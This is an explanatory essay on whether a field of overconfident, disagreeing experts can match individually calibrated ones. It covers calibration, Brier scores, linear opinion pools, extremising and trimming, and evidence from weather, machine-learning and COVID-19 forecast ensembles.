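# Can a field's disagreement substitute for each member's calibration?

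## The question and the terms it needs

Social epistemology is the part of philosophy that studies how other people help, and sometimes hinder, our efforts to find out what is true. One of its recurring puzzles concerns groups that face an uncertain future, such as a research field or a government's advisers. The members of such a group might all hold the same measured view of what is coming, or each might be too sure of a different outcome, so that an observer finds the measured view only by looking at all of them together. The puzzle is whether the overconfident group can do as well as the measured one, and at which tasks.

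The idea that disagreement might help a field goes back at least to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently, so they back different theories. Kuhn wrote in 1970 that this variability "may serve functions essential to science". D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, calls this one of Kuhn's most profound arguments and says it has been sadly neglected.

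Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem with a fable about chemistry. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory, which explained burning by the release of a substance, to degree 0.51, and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that swaps the two numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession believes in phlogiston in the morning and switches to Lavoisier's theory once news of the experiment spreads. Kitcher thinks that anyone responsible for chemistry as a whole would reject this arrangement and would rather that "some scientists were not quite so clear-headed".

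Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, named the general claim that rational people can form an irrational group and irrational people can form a rational one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* credits Smart with the term "Mandevillian intelligence" for the second possibility. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues modelled scientists as a network of learners who see their neighbours' results, and compared four standards of good inquiry. Some versions of the thesis came out true and others false, depending on what the group is supposed to be good at. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, consider the logical point an important lesson but urge scepticism towards people who apply the second half of the thesis to real groups.

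### Two fields, three scenarios

Suppose a new disease has appeared and a hundred researchers must prepare for it, but nobody yet knows whether it spreads mainly through the air (A), through water (B) or by insects (C). The available evidence supports a chance of 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. Air filters don't stop mosquitoes, so it matters which route each researcher prepares for.

In field one, all hundred researchers assign the three scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. In field two, the members split into three camps, each certain of a different scenario.

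A *scenario* here is one of several mutually exclusive ways the future may go, for which different preparations pay off. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the word more loosely. In *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, it describes scenarios as plausible and internally consistent futures, and says they are not predictions or forecasts. Such futures may overlap and need no probabilities, whereas A, B and C exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 100%. Scenarios must also differ in which preparations pay off, so if one piece of equipment worked equally well against airborne and waterborne disease, A and B would count as a single scenario for the people building it.

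A *hedge* is a spread of effort that leaves the group tolerably prepared whichever scenario comes. A field whose members hold every opinion still has no hedge if its only funder pays only for air filters. Token effort may also be too little. If ninety-eight people prepare for scenario A and one each for B and C, the two working alone may have very little ready if B or C happens.

### Calibration, and how little it guarantees

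A person has good *calibration* when the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) illustrates this with rain forecasts. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which they said roughly 30%. When the frequency of rain is plotted against the forecast probability, a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

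*Overconfidence* means giving probabilities that are more extreme, or ranges that are narrower, than one's track record supports. Psychologists also use the word for people who think too well of their own abilities, but a modest person can be overconfident in the sense meant here. Suppose the researchers met many questions with the same odds as the disease, and one member was always certain of the most likely scenario. Half of the scenarios this member called certain would happen, and so would a quarter of those the member called impossible. A colleague who was always certain of the 20% scenario would do worse, because only a fifth of the scenarios the colleague called certain would happen, along with 40% of those the colleague called impossible.

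*What is calibration*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, points out that calibration makes sense only relative to some set or sequence of statements. The disease in the example occurs only once, so if it turns out to spread through water, that single result neither confirms nor refutes the 30% that field one gave it. Anyone who accuses a researcher of overconfidence about a one-off future must therefore rely on the researcher's record with other questions, or on a view about how much the present evidence supports. The example stipulates the odds, which real fields can't do.

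The members of field two also cannot count on finding the fault by examining their own beliefs. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who takes each day's results into account before the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. He treats this as an embarrassment for the theory, since no realistic forecaster is that certain. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still badly overconfident, and the only way to find out is to compare the forecasts with what happened.

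A forecaster can also be calibrated without being very informative. Dawid notes that a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day would be calibrated. Listeners would learn nothing about tomorrow that they couldn't find in an almanac.

The same thing can happen with the three scenarios. Suppose early signs justify a forecast of 80/15/5 on half of comparable occasions and 20/45/35 on the other half. The average is 50/30/20. A forecaster who ignores the signs and always says 50/30/20 is calibrated. So is one who uses the signs to choose between the two forecasts, but only this second forecaster can tell when to stop ordering air filters.

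These two forecasters always disagree, and both are calibrated, so disagreement does not prove overconfidence. The contrast between field one and field two leaves out a third kind of field, in which calibrated people disagree because they know different things.

Statisticians tell the expert from the almanac by also looking at *sharpness*, which is how concentrated a forecast is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. They simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting in which one forecaster knew the current state of the atmosphere and another ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution. Both passed a standard calibration test, but the second forecaster's ranges were about 40% wider.

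A more unusual competitor in the same simulation, taken from the meteorologist Hamill, bears directly on field two. A chief forecaster randomly assigns each day's forecast to one of three students. One student aims too high, another aims too low, and the third gives ranges that are too wide. The office's combined record strays from perfect calibration by about a third of a percentage point at most, yet every forecast it issues is faulty. The good record describes the office's forecasts over the long run, but a customer who needs Tuesday's forecast gets one from whichever student was on duty.

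### A forecast, a division of effort, and learning

That customer wanted a forecast. A field produces other things as well, and it can be good at one and poor at another.

A *forecast* goes to someone who has to make a decision, such as a health minister with one budget who wants to know how likely each scenario is. In field one, any researcher the minister asks will answer 50/30/20. In field two, each researcher will give 100% to one scenario, and which scenario that is depends on whom the minister asks. The minister's staff could instead poll all hundred researchers and average their answers, which would give the relative sizes of the camps. The quality of that forecast can be judged by scoring it against what happens. But somebody has to conduct the poll and then trust the average over a hundred experts who are all sure that it is wrong.

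The *division of effort* is how many people work on each of filters, water and insects. In field two, people work on what they believe in, so each team is as large as its camp and no averaging is needed. Whether the teams are the right sizes depends on the odds and on how much each additional researcher adds to each preparation.

*Learning over time* is the way a field's beliefs and work change as evidence comes in. Suppose a study produces a result that is twice as likely if insects carry the disease as it would be under either of the other scenarios. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, has the members of field one double the weight of C and rescale, which takes them from 50/30/20 to about 42/25/33. In field two nobody moves. Twice zero is zero, and a member who starts at 100% stays there unless something happens that the favoured scenario rules out altogether.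 (Actual people who say they are certain are seldom at a literal 100%, so they do move, only slowly.)

That makes field two look hopeless at learning, but somebody had to carry out the insect study. If everyone in field one is working on filters, the study may never be done, and they would have no result to learn from. A field needs people who produce evidence and people who respond to it, but they can be different people.

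A field can also supply one of the three products well and another badly on the same day. Field two might have useful work under way on filters, water and insects when the minister calls someone from the water camp, who says with complete assurance that the whole budget should go on water. At that moment the field is hedging reasonably well, but the advice it gives the minister is dangerous.

Philosophers have mostly studied these products separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has separate headings, each with its own models, for the pooling of probabilities, the rewards that steer scientists towards different problems, and the networks through which researchers learn from one another. We can't use a theorem about how a network learns to determine what a minister hears on the phone.

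### What the comparison takes for granted

Researchers who share a view don't have to do the same work. A member of field one can think A is the most likely scenario, notice that ninety colleagues are already working on it, and turn to insects without changing any probabilities. If we instead assume that all hundred members build air filters because A is the favourite, field two looks wise merely for having anyone on B and C.

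Kitcher considered separating *belief* in a theory from *pursuit* of it, so that every chemist could believe the better-supported theory while some pursued the other. He was reluctant to accept this solution, arguing that people who want true beliefs for themselves have the same reason to pursue the better-supported theory as to believe it, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. Working on a theory they consider inferior begins to look rational only when they think of themselves as members of a community with a common goal.

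This reply seems to matter less for preparations than for theories. Someone who designs mosquito nets against a 20% chance that insects carry the disease isn't assuming that they do, and if they don't, some netting is wasted but nobody has held a false belief. Even for theories, the reply is disputed. *Research Motivations and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, a LessWrong review of Kitcher's paper, objects that chemists who saw 0.51 against 0.49 would suspend judgement and explore both sides. That is plausible for a near-tie, but the review concedes that it may be harder to say when the evidence leans heavily one way, which is when an unpopular option most needs someone to work on it.

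The same dispute has arisen in terms of calibration. Wei Dai (2010), in *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality*, argued that a group sometimes does better with "a spread of individual levels of confidence about the individually rational level". An overconfident member will work out an idea's applications, and an excessively sceptical one will look for its flaws. A commenter answered that ideal agents who agreed on the probabilities could divide the work without changing their confidence, because a line of work is more worthwhile to join when fewer people are on it. Whether actual researchers would spread out depends on their incentives and whether they can coordinate. Either way, a fair comparison can't begin by assuming that everyone in field one works on A.

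The other hidden assumption favours field two. Wei Dai's spread lies around the rational level, with errors on both sides of it. In the three-scenario example, the matching assumption is that the camps contain fifty, thirty and twenty people, but the members' certainty does not produce that split. If all hundred read the same evidence and each treats the most likely scenario as certain, then all hundred are certain of A, and field two has one camp.

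For the camps to match the odds, each member would have to land in a camp with a probability equal to that scenario's chance, perhaps because each has seen a different fragment of the evidence. If the hundred members landed independently, the A camp would typically be about five people above or below fifty, and the C camp about four above or below twenty, which is close enough for most purposes. But people also join camps because of who taught them, what their friends think and where the grants are, and everyone could be just as certain if the split were 85/10/5 or 10/20/70. Since nobody in field two believes the odds are 50/30/20, something other than the members' own probabilities has to keep the camps near that split.

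## Averaging forecasts: how overconfident members can make a calibrated group

Suppose the camps in field two do match the odds, and the minister's staff run their poll. Fifty researchers put 100% on air, thirty put it on water and twenty on insects, so the average probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. This kind of average is called a *linear pool*. Members' weights can differ, as long as they are positive and add up to one. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to a 1961 paper by Stone and describes the equal-weight version as the most popular way to combine expert forecasts.

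By averaging, the staff have arrived at exactly the forecast that any member of field one would have given them. We need a way to grade forecasts to see what the averaging achieved and how easily it could have failed.

### Grading a forecast

The *Brier score*, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), is the sum of the squared differences between the probability forecast for each scenario and its outcome, which is 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 100% for the wrong scenario scores 2, so lower is better.

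If the disease turns out to spread through the air, the forecast 50/30/20 scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. It scores 0.78 if the answer is water and 0.98 if the answer is insects. Weighting these scores by the probabilities of the three answers gives an expected score of 0.62. Nobody with the same evidence can expect to do better, because the expected score of any other forecast is 0.62 plus its squared distance from 50/30/20.

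A researcher who is certain scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong. Members of the air camp are wrong half the time, so their expected score is 1.0. The expected score is 1.4 for the water camp and 1.6 for the insect camp. The average across the hundred members of field two is 1.24, exactly twice the score of their pooled forecast.

### Error and spread

The drop from 1.24 to 0.62 follows from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome. Take a single scenario. Let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, let pₖ be the probability that member k gives it, and let p be the average of the members' probabilities. Member k's error splits into two parts:

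y − pₖ = (y − p) − (pₖ − p)

Square both sides:

(y − pₖ)² = (y − p)² − 2(y − p)(pₖ − p) + (pₖ − p)²

Now average over the members. The middle term disappears, because the members' deviations from their own average cancel out. What remains, after rearranging, is:

group error = average member error − spread of the members around the group forecast

Adding up the scenarios gives the same equation for the whole Brier score. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) works through the same steps with unequal weights. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to AI forecasters and credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives a simple case in which a forecast of 50% scores better on average than a coin flip between 100% and 0%, whatever the true outcome.

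In field two the spread is 0.62. If the answer is air, the average member scores 1.0 and the pool scores 0.38; if it is water, they score 1.4 and 0.78. The gap is 0.62 either way because the spread depends only on the forecasts. The minister's staff can therefore calculate the spread on the day of the poll, long before anyone can calculate an error. The table below shows why the spread is nevertheless a poor measure of how well a field is doing.

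| Members' views | Average member's expected score | Spread | Group's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field one: everyone says 50/30/20 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Certain members, split 50/30/20 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Certain members, split 80/15/5 | 1.09 | 0.335 | 0.755 |
| Certain members, split 20/30/50 | 1.42 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Certain members, split 10/20/70 | 1.50 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Everyone certain of air | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

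A field split 20/30/50 has as much spread as one split 50/30/20, but its members are more often wrong, and so is its pooled forecast. A field split 10/20/70 does slightly worse than one in which everybody is certain of the same thing. The identity guarantees that a group with any disagreement beats its average member, but it doesn't determine how the group compares with a calibrated person.

The 80/15/5 split is a more likely failure. Its members are better forecasters on average than those of the 50/30/20 field, because more of them back the best-supported scenario, but their pooled forecast is worse. A researcher who is certain of the water scenario and becomes certain of the air scenario instead improves their expected score from 1.4 to 1.0. If everyone joins the air camp, each member has the best expected score possible for someone who is certain, but averaging their identical forecasts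 changes nothing.

The result also depends on the kind of average. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the identity to other ways of scoring, but how the forecasts must be combined then depends on the score. For the logarithmic score, another common way to grade probabilities, the matching rule multiplies the members' probabilities together and rescales the products. This rule fails in field two. Each scenario has at least fifty members who give it zero probability, so all three products are zero and cannot be rescaled.

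### Two people with one clue each

In the three-scenario example, the camps have the right sizes by assumption. A smaller example shows how overconfidence can compensate for a fault in averaging when the members have real evidence.

An event has even prior odds, or a 50% chance, and two people each see one clue about it. Each clue is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event is going to happen. The clues are independent given the outcome, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. A favourable clue multiplies the odds by four, because 80% is four times 20%. Someone who sees only one favourable clue should therefore say 80%. If both clues are favourable, the odds are 16 to 1, and the chance is 16/17, or about 94%. If the clues conflict, they cancel out and the chance is 50%.

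If both members are calibrated and both clues are favourable, each says 80%, so the average is also 80%, which is too low. Suppose instead that both are overconfident and each is 94% confident based on one clue. Each is right only 80% of the time, but their average is calibrated whether the clues are both favourable (94%), both unfavourable (6%) or in conflict (50%).

| What the members do | Average when both clues are favourable | One member's expected score | Expected score of the average |
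|---|---|---|---|
| Each reports 80% | 80% | 0.320 | 0.262 |
| Each reports 94% | 94% | 0.360 | 0.235 |
| Each reports 100% | 100% | 0.400 | 0.240 |
| They share their clues, then report | 94% | 0.235 | 0.235 |

The overconfident pair forecast worse individually than the calibrated pair, but their average forecast is better. Even two people who treat a single clue as proof produce a better average than the calibrated pair.

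Each calibrated member holds back from certainty to allow for evidence they haven't seen. The other member has seen some of that evidence, but the average keeps both allowances in full, so it is underconfident. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this double counting, because each forecast gives some weight to the prior odds and a combined forecast should include that weight only once. Overconfident members each leave out some of that weight, and with two people who both say 94%, the omissions happen to add up to the right amount.

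Small changes break this result. Suppose a third person has a third clue. If all three clues are favourable, the odds are 64 to 1, so everyone would have to say 98% for the average to be right. If two are favourable and one is not, the unfavourable clue cancels one of the favourable ones and the true chance is 80%, but the average of the three forecasts can't exceed 67% even if all three people are certain. So with three members, no level of overconfidence makes the average right in every case. And if the original two people had both seen the same clue, their average of 94% would be too high.

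Members who share their clues avoid these difficulties. Both arrive at 94%, 50% or 6%, depending on the evidence, the group forecast is as good as the overconfident pair's, and a minister can ask either member and get a sound answer. The members don't even need to meet, because staff who know the set-up can tell from a calibrated report of 80% which way the member's clue pointed, and can multiply the odds themselves. Averaging the calibrated pair's reports discarded some of this information.

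*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) calls combining the information behind forecasts "the theoretically optimal strategy". It also quotes Dawid and two co-authors, who thought this was almost always impossible because there may be too much data, companies may keep it confidential, and experts may be unable to identify what their intuitions are based on. When people can't explain the clues they used, averaging their conclusions may be the only option.

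People who talk may also start to echo one another. In *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, Skipper imagines a quiz show where teams of 99 answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote after seeing their captain's answer. The captain is right 80% of the time and everyone else 60%. The team is right 80% of the time if the others sensibly defer to the captain, but about 98% of the time if they stubbornly ignore the captain.

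Skipper points out that a team can have independent votes without anyone holding an overconfident belief, because members can believe one thing and vote another way. They can trust the captain and still vote on their *independent impression*, which is what they would believe from their own reasoning before adjusting towards others' opinions. Independent voting doesn't always help. If the captain is right 90% of the time and the others only 55%, a team that ignores the captain is right about 86% of the time and would do better to defer. Forecasters can also separate the two, by sending their independent impressions to whoever computes the average and giving their considered views over the telephone.

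### Why calibrated forecasts average to an underconfident one

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that for continuous quantities, such as a cost or a failure rate, a linear pool of well-calibrated experts can only be worse calibrated than they are. Hora also showed, by example and with data from experts in a large risk study, that an equal-weight pool of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than its members. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as experts were added, up to five or six, and only modestly after that.

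Field two behaves similarly. If members who are each certain join camps independently, with probabilities equal to the true odds, the expected score of a pool of n members is 0.62 × (1 + 1/n). One member scores 1.24, five score 0.74 and a hundred score 0.63. Pooling five people therefore achieves four fifths of the improvement possible from averaging, provided nothing pushes them all towards the same camp. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, later tested four simple ways of combining people's ranges on data from two earlier studies and found that combining them reduced the usual overconfidence.

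Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that, for events that either happen or don't, any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness. The theorem applies to the field in which calibrated people disagree because they know different things, but not to field one, where everyone gives the same forecast and averaging changes nothing.

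The identity between error and spread shows why. When a calibrated forecaster gives a yes-or-no event a probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the forecaster's long-run average of p × y therefore equals the long-run average of p². For a pool that averages several such forecasters, the average of p × y is the mean of the members' averages, so it equals the mean of their squared forecasts. But the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares, by an amount equal to the spread. The pool's average of p × y is therefore larger than its average of p², which means the pool is uncalibrated unless its members never differ.

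The direction of the inequality shows that the pool is, on the whole, underconfident. Events happen more often than it forecasts when its forecasts are high, and less often when they are low. In the two-clue example, when the clues agree, the calibrated pair's average is 30 points away from 50%, while the true chance is 44 points away.

Gneiting and Ranjan extend the result to numerical quantities and explain why pooling works better for overconfident members. Their explanation uses the percentile at which the true value landed in each past forecast. These percentiles are spread evenly for a calibrated forecaster, but too many are near 0 or 100 for an overconfident one. The pool's percentile is the average of the members' percentiles. Unless these are perfectly correlated, their average varies less than the most variable of them, so pooling tends to draw the results towards the middle. This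 corrects for overconfidence, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps explain why linear pools have worked so well in practice, but it makes a pool of calibrated members underconfident. The correction is not guaranteed to be the right size, and when every member's ranges are already too wide, there may be no choice of weights that repairs the pool.

In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue more broadly that a weighted average of different forecasts does not behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. Even if each forecast is reasonable given some body of evidence, no body of evidence would make their average the right forecast.

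### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, asked the same question about ensembles of neural networks that classify images. One of their propositions is that if every member is "globally" calibrated, the average is too, which appears to contradict Ranjan and Gneiting.

Both results are correct because they use different definitions of calibration. Global calibration requires only that the average probability for each category, over all cases, equals the frequency of that category. If every member meets this condition, so does their average. Ranjan and Gneiting use the ordinary definition, which requires the probability to match the frequency at every level of the forecast. The calibrated pair with two clues passes the global test, since their pooled forecasts average 50% and the event happens half the time. It fails the stricter test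 because the event happens 94% of the time when the pooled forecast is 80%. Someone making a decision from a single forecast needs the stricter kind of calibration.

Wu and Gales built an artificial example of the same failure. They generated a million cases, each with its own true probabilities for four categories. Each of ten members paired the cases at random and gave both cases in a pair the average of their true probabilities. Every member was perfectly calibrated, but each had averaged different pairs. The average of the ten members' forecasts passed the global test but failed the stricter one.

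Another of their propositions concerns only the category a forecaster considers most likely. Members may have different favourites, and each gives its own favourite at least as much probability as it gives the group's favourite. The group's confidence in its favourite therefore can't exceed the members' average confidence in theirs. If the members' confidence matches their accuracy, a group that is more accurate than its average member must be underconfident.

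An average forecast can be much less confident than the group's accuracy warrants. Suppose three people have independent clues, and each gives their answer an 80% probability and is right 80% of the time. Their majority is right 90% of the time, but the average probability they give to the majority's answer is only 70%. Wu and Gales also found underconfidence when they combined calibrated networks on a standard image dataset, and they recommend calibrating the final average instead of the members.

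They add that the general case still lacks a final theoretical answer. Ranjan and Gneiting seem to have mostly answered the question for the stricter definition, because their theorem applies to each category separately.

### Correcting the average

Forecasters can correct an average that is too cautious by pushing it towards 0% or 100%, which they call *extremising*. A common method converts the average into odds and raises the odds to some power. In the two-clue example, a power of two gives exactly the right answers, turning 4 to 1 into 16 to 1 and leaving even odds unchanged.

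*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives two reasons why moving an average forecast away from 50% often helps. Near the ends of the scale, random error has more room on one side than on the other, so it pulls the average towards 50%. Forecasters also keep their estimates closer to 50% to allow for what they don't know, but the group knows more than any one of them. If five people each say 60% because of five independent clues, and the prior odds were even, the right answer is about 88%.

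How far to push the average depends on facts that the forecasts don't reveal, such as how much the members' information overlaps. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that the average should be extremised less when members share information, and sometimes even pulled back. The base rate matters too. Suppose the event in the two-clue example had a prior chance of 10%. A member with one favourable clue should then say 31%, and with both clues the chance is 64%. The usual formula pushes the average away from 50%, so with a power of two it lowers an average of 31% to 16% when it should raise it. For this reason Lichtendahl and colleagues measure extremeness from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, they count a 40% forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30% one.

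*Trimming* removes some of the forecasts before averaging. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* recommends dropping the highest and lowest forecasts when a diverse crowd makes the pool underconfident. When the members are overconfident and much alike, it recommends dropping the moderate forecasts to widen the pool. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* (Grushka-Cockayne, Jose and Lichtendahl, 2017) considers members who are overconfident and have also read too much into their data. In its model, the average forecast gives ranges that contain the truth too often, and the median gives ranges that contain it too seldom. Taking the median amounts to trimming nearly everything, so moderate trimming can give ranges that contain the truth at a rate between the two.

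Either remedy makes the forecast worse for field two when its camps match the odds. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling turns 50/30/20 into about 66/24/11 and worsens the expected score from 0.62 to 0.66. Trimming is more dangerous. If the staff drop the twenty highest and twenty lowest forecasts for each scenario, they remove everyone who believes in insects. After rescaling, the forecast is 75/25/0, and the minister would be told that mosquito nets are pointless.

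The staff can't tell from a poll alone whether their average needs adjusting, or in which direction. If the average is 80%, the right probability might be 80%, or 94%, or, if the members are all too sure, 65%. To find out, someone has to compare many earlier averages with what happened. Lichtendahl and colleagues could do that because they had data on about a million home loans and 73,000 used cars, so they fitted their formula on one part of the data and tested it on another.

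Using a correction from elsewhere is riskier. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that extremising has performed well on geopolitical questions but objects that the amount of extremising is a free parameter. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) extremised the averaged forecasts of AI models by a fixed amount taken from earlier work. The Brier score got about 1.7% worse, even though language models' tendency to hedge towards 50% gave reason to expect an improvement.

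The minister's staff are dealing with one new disease and have no earlier average forecasts for it. They could check how the same researchers did on past outbreaks, if enough of those researchers made forecasts. The staff would then be assuming that the researchers are wrong about this disease in the same way, and to the same degree, as they were about the others.

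## Evidence from weather, epidemic and machine-learning forecasts

Weather services have the track record that the minister's staff lack. They can run today's computer models of the atmosphere on decades of past seasons and compare the forecasts with the actual weather. These models often give ranges that are too narrow, so weather services also have plenty of overconfident models to study.

A forecasting centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and uses the share of runs in which an event occurs as the event's probability. The runs all share the model's faults, so they can agree closely and still be wrong. A *multi-model* forecast combines runs from several models. If each model contributes the same number of runs, the result is a linear pool with equal weights.

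### Forecasts with adjustable overconfidence

It is hard to tell why a pool of real models succeeds, because the models differ in many ways at once. In *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) therefore generated artificial forecasts whose skill and overconfidence they could set separately. A pool could beat the best model in it, but only if the models were overconfident. Adding even a plainly worse model could then improve the pool.

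Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, explains this by dividing the weather into a predictable signal and unpredictable noise. A calibrated model's runs centre on the signal and scatter as widely as the noise does. An overconfident model's runs scatter less than the noise and centre on the wrong value. If the models' errors are independent, merging the runs both moves the centre towards the signal and widens the range.

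Suppose the noise typically shifts the temperature by 1 degree, each model's centre is typically off by 0.8 degrees, and its runs scatter by 0.6 degrees. (These are root-mean-square figures.)

| Forecast | Typical distance from its centre to the outcome | Spread of its runs |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| One model, with its range widened to fit its record | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Four models pooled | 1.08 | 0.92 |
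| Very many models pooled | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The large pool is perfectly calibrated because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the scatter each model leaves out matches the size of its error. This match is luck, as it is when the camps match the odds. Larger errors would make the pool underconfident, and smaller ones would leave it overconfident.

Weigel and colleagues also found that widening one model's range didn't seem to work as well as pooling. In the table, widening makes the single model's range wide enough but leaves its centre in the wrong place. Stockdale (2015) adds, in a set of course slides titled *Multi-model ensemble prediction on seasonal timescales*, that widening treats every forecast alike, whereas disagreement between models shows which forecasts deserve less trust.

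Pooling's advantage shrinks when models make the same mistakes. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2009), in *Seasonal Ensemble Forecasts*, compared pooling with a correction that rescales a model's forecasts to make them calibrated. With only a few models and correlated errors, a corrected single model could do about as well as a pool. The best forecasts seemed to come from pooling the models and then correcting the pool. Correcting the models before pooling them added little, which fits Wu and Gales's advice to calibrate the final average instead of the members.

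Combining models can improve forecasts even when the models aren't overconfident. The calibrated pair with two clues gained from averaging because each had information the other lacked. In Weigel's explanation, all the models receive the same signal, so calibrated models have no extra information to combine. In *Comment on ‘Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill’*, Weigel and Bowler (2009) built two improved versions of the artificial forecasts, and combining calibrated models could help in only one of them. They argue that this version may suit forecasts for the coming days, while the other may suit seasonal forecasts.

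### Seven models of the coming season

Weigel and colleagues checked their result on real forecasts from DEMETER, a European project that ran seven climate models on past seasons. Slides by Weigel (2011), in *Multimodels on seasonal to multidecadal time-scales*, show that pooled temperature forecasts from two of the models beat the better model's forecasts in places where both models were highly overconfident.

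Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005), in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, give scores for all seven models. In one test, the models forecast whether summer temperatures in the tropics would be above average for the years 1980 to 2001. Every model was overconfident. The paper uses a version of the Brier score on which 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always giving the long-run frequency, and negative scores are worse than that. The single models scored between −0.064 and 0.095, and the pooled forecast scored 0.204.

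The pool had an unfair advantage because it contained 63 runs and each model had only nine. Hagedorn and colleagues therefore compared 54 runs of one model with 54 runs drawn at random from all seven models. The mixture did better, scoring 0.222 for 1987 to 1999 against the single model's 0.170.

One of their examples closely resembles field two. Two models gave a 100% chance that the temperature in one place would be more than a degree above normal, and the other five gave 0%. The pooled forecast was about 30%, and the temperature did exceed that threshold. Either of the two successful models gave a better forecast than the pool, but it would have been hard to know beforehand which models to choose. When Hagedorn and colleagues ranked the models' forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures for eight combinations of season and lead time, six of the seven models came first at least once.

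Choosing a single forecaster is easier when one is consistently better. In *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012) examined forecasts up to 15 days ahead, mainly for the winter of 2008–09. A pool of forecasts from nine centres did no better than the best centre alone, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A pool of the best four did better, but only if it included the European Centre.

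They then corrected the European Centre's own forecasts, using the errors its model made at the same time of year in the previous 18 years. The corrected forecasts were as good as the pool's or better. This suggests that, with a long enough record, calibrating one good forecaster could replace the disagreement of several.

### Trees that disagree by design

Machine-learning engineers deliberately build something like field two. A *random forest* averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts cases with a series of simple questions. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and uses questions drawn from random subsets of what is known about each case. Single trees tend to fit quirks of their own sample that don't hold more generally, and their predictions are overconfident.

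Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues used random forests to test their theory about averaging forecasters with both faults. On several well-known data sets, trimming the trees' forecasts before averaging them significantly improved accuracy. This supports their claim that the plain average is not the best way to combine such members, although it works well enough to have made random forests popular.

Engineers control the procedure that makes the trees disagree. Each tree gets its own random sample, so much of the sampling error differs from tree to tree and averages out. Researchers don't get a random sample of the evidence or hear a random selection of the arguments. Engineers can also use cases with known answers to check whether trimming has removed noise or something valuable, which the minister's staff couldn't do before dropping everyone who favored the insect hypothesis.

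### The COVID-19 forecasting hubs

From April 2020, research teams sent weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and they added forecasts of cases in July. Each forecast covered the next one to four weeks and gave a set of percentiles instead of a single number. The hub's staff combined the forecasts, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the result in its official forecasts. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports what the staff learned about combining them.

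The hub at first averaged the teams' percentiles, but in July 2020 it switched to their median, with every team weighted equally. The two methods had similar scores in most weeks, but a few extreme forecasts occasionally made the average badly wrong. Some of these forecasts came from software errors and others from odd data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's figures showed a large spike in deaths that a later version of the data moved to earlier dates. Some forecasts made before that revision were wildly wrong.

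Giving more weight to teams with good records did not consistently beat the plain median in tests by Ray and colleagues. They picked the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. They fixed this method in advance and tested it from May 2021 to March 2022. It beat the median for US deaths but did worse for US cases. On data from a similar hub covering 32 European countries, it did worse for both deaths and cases.

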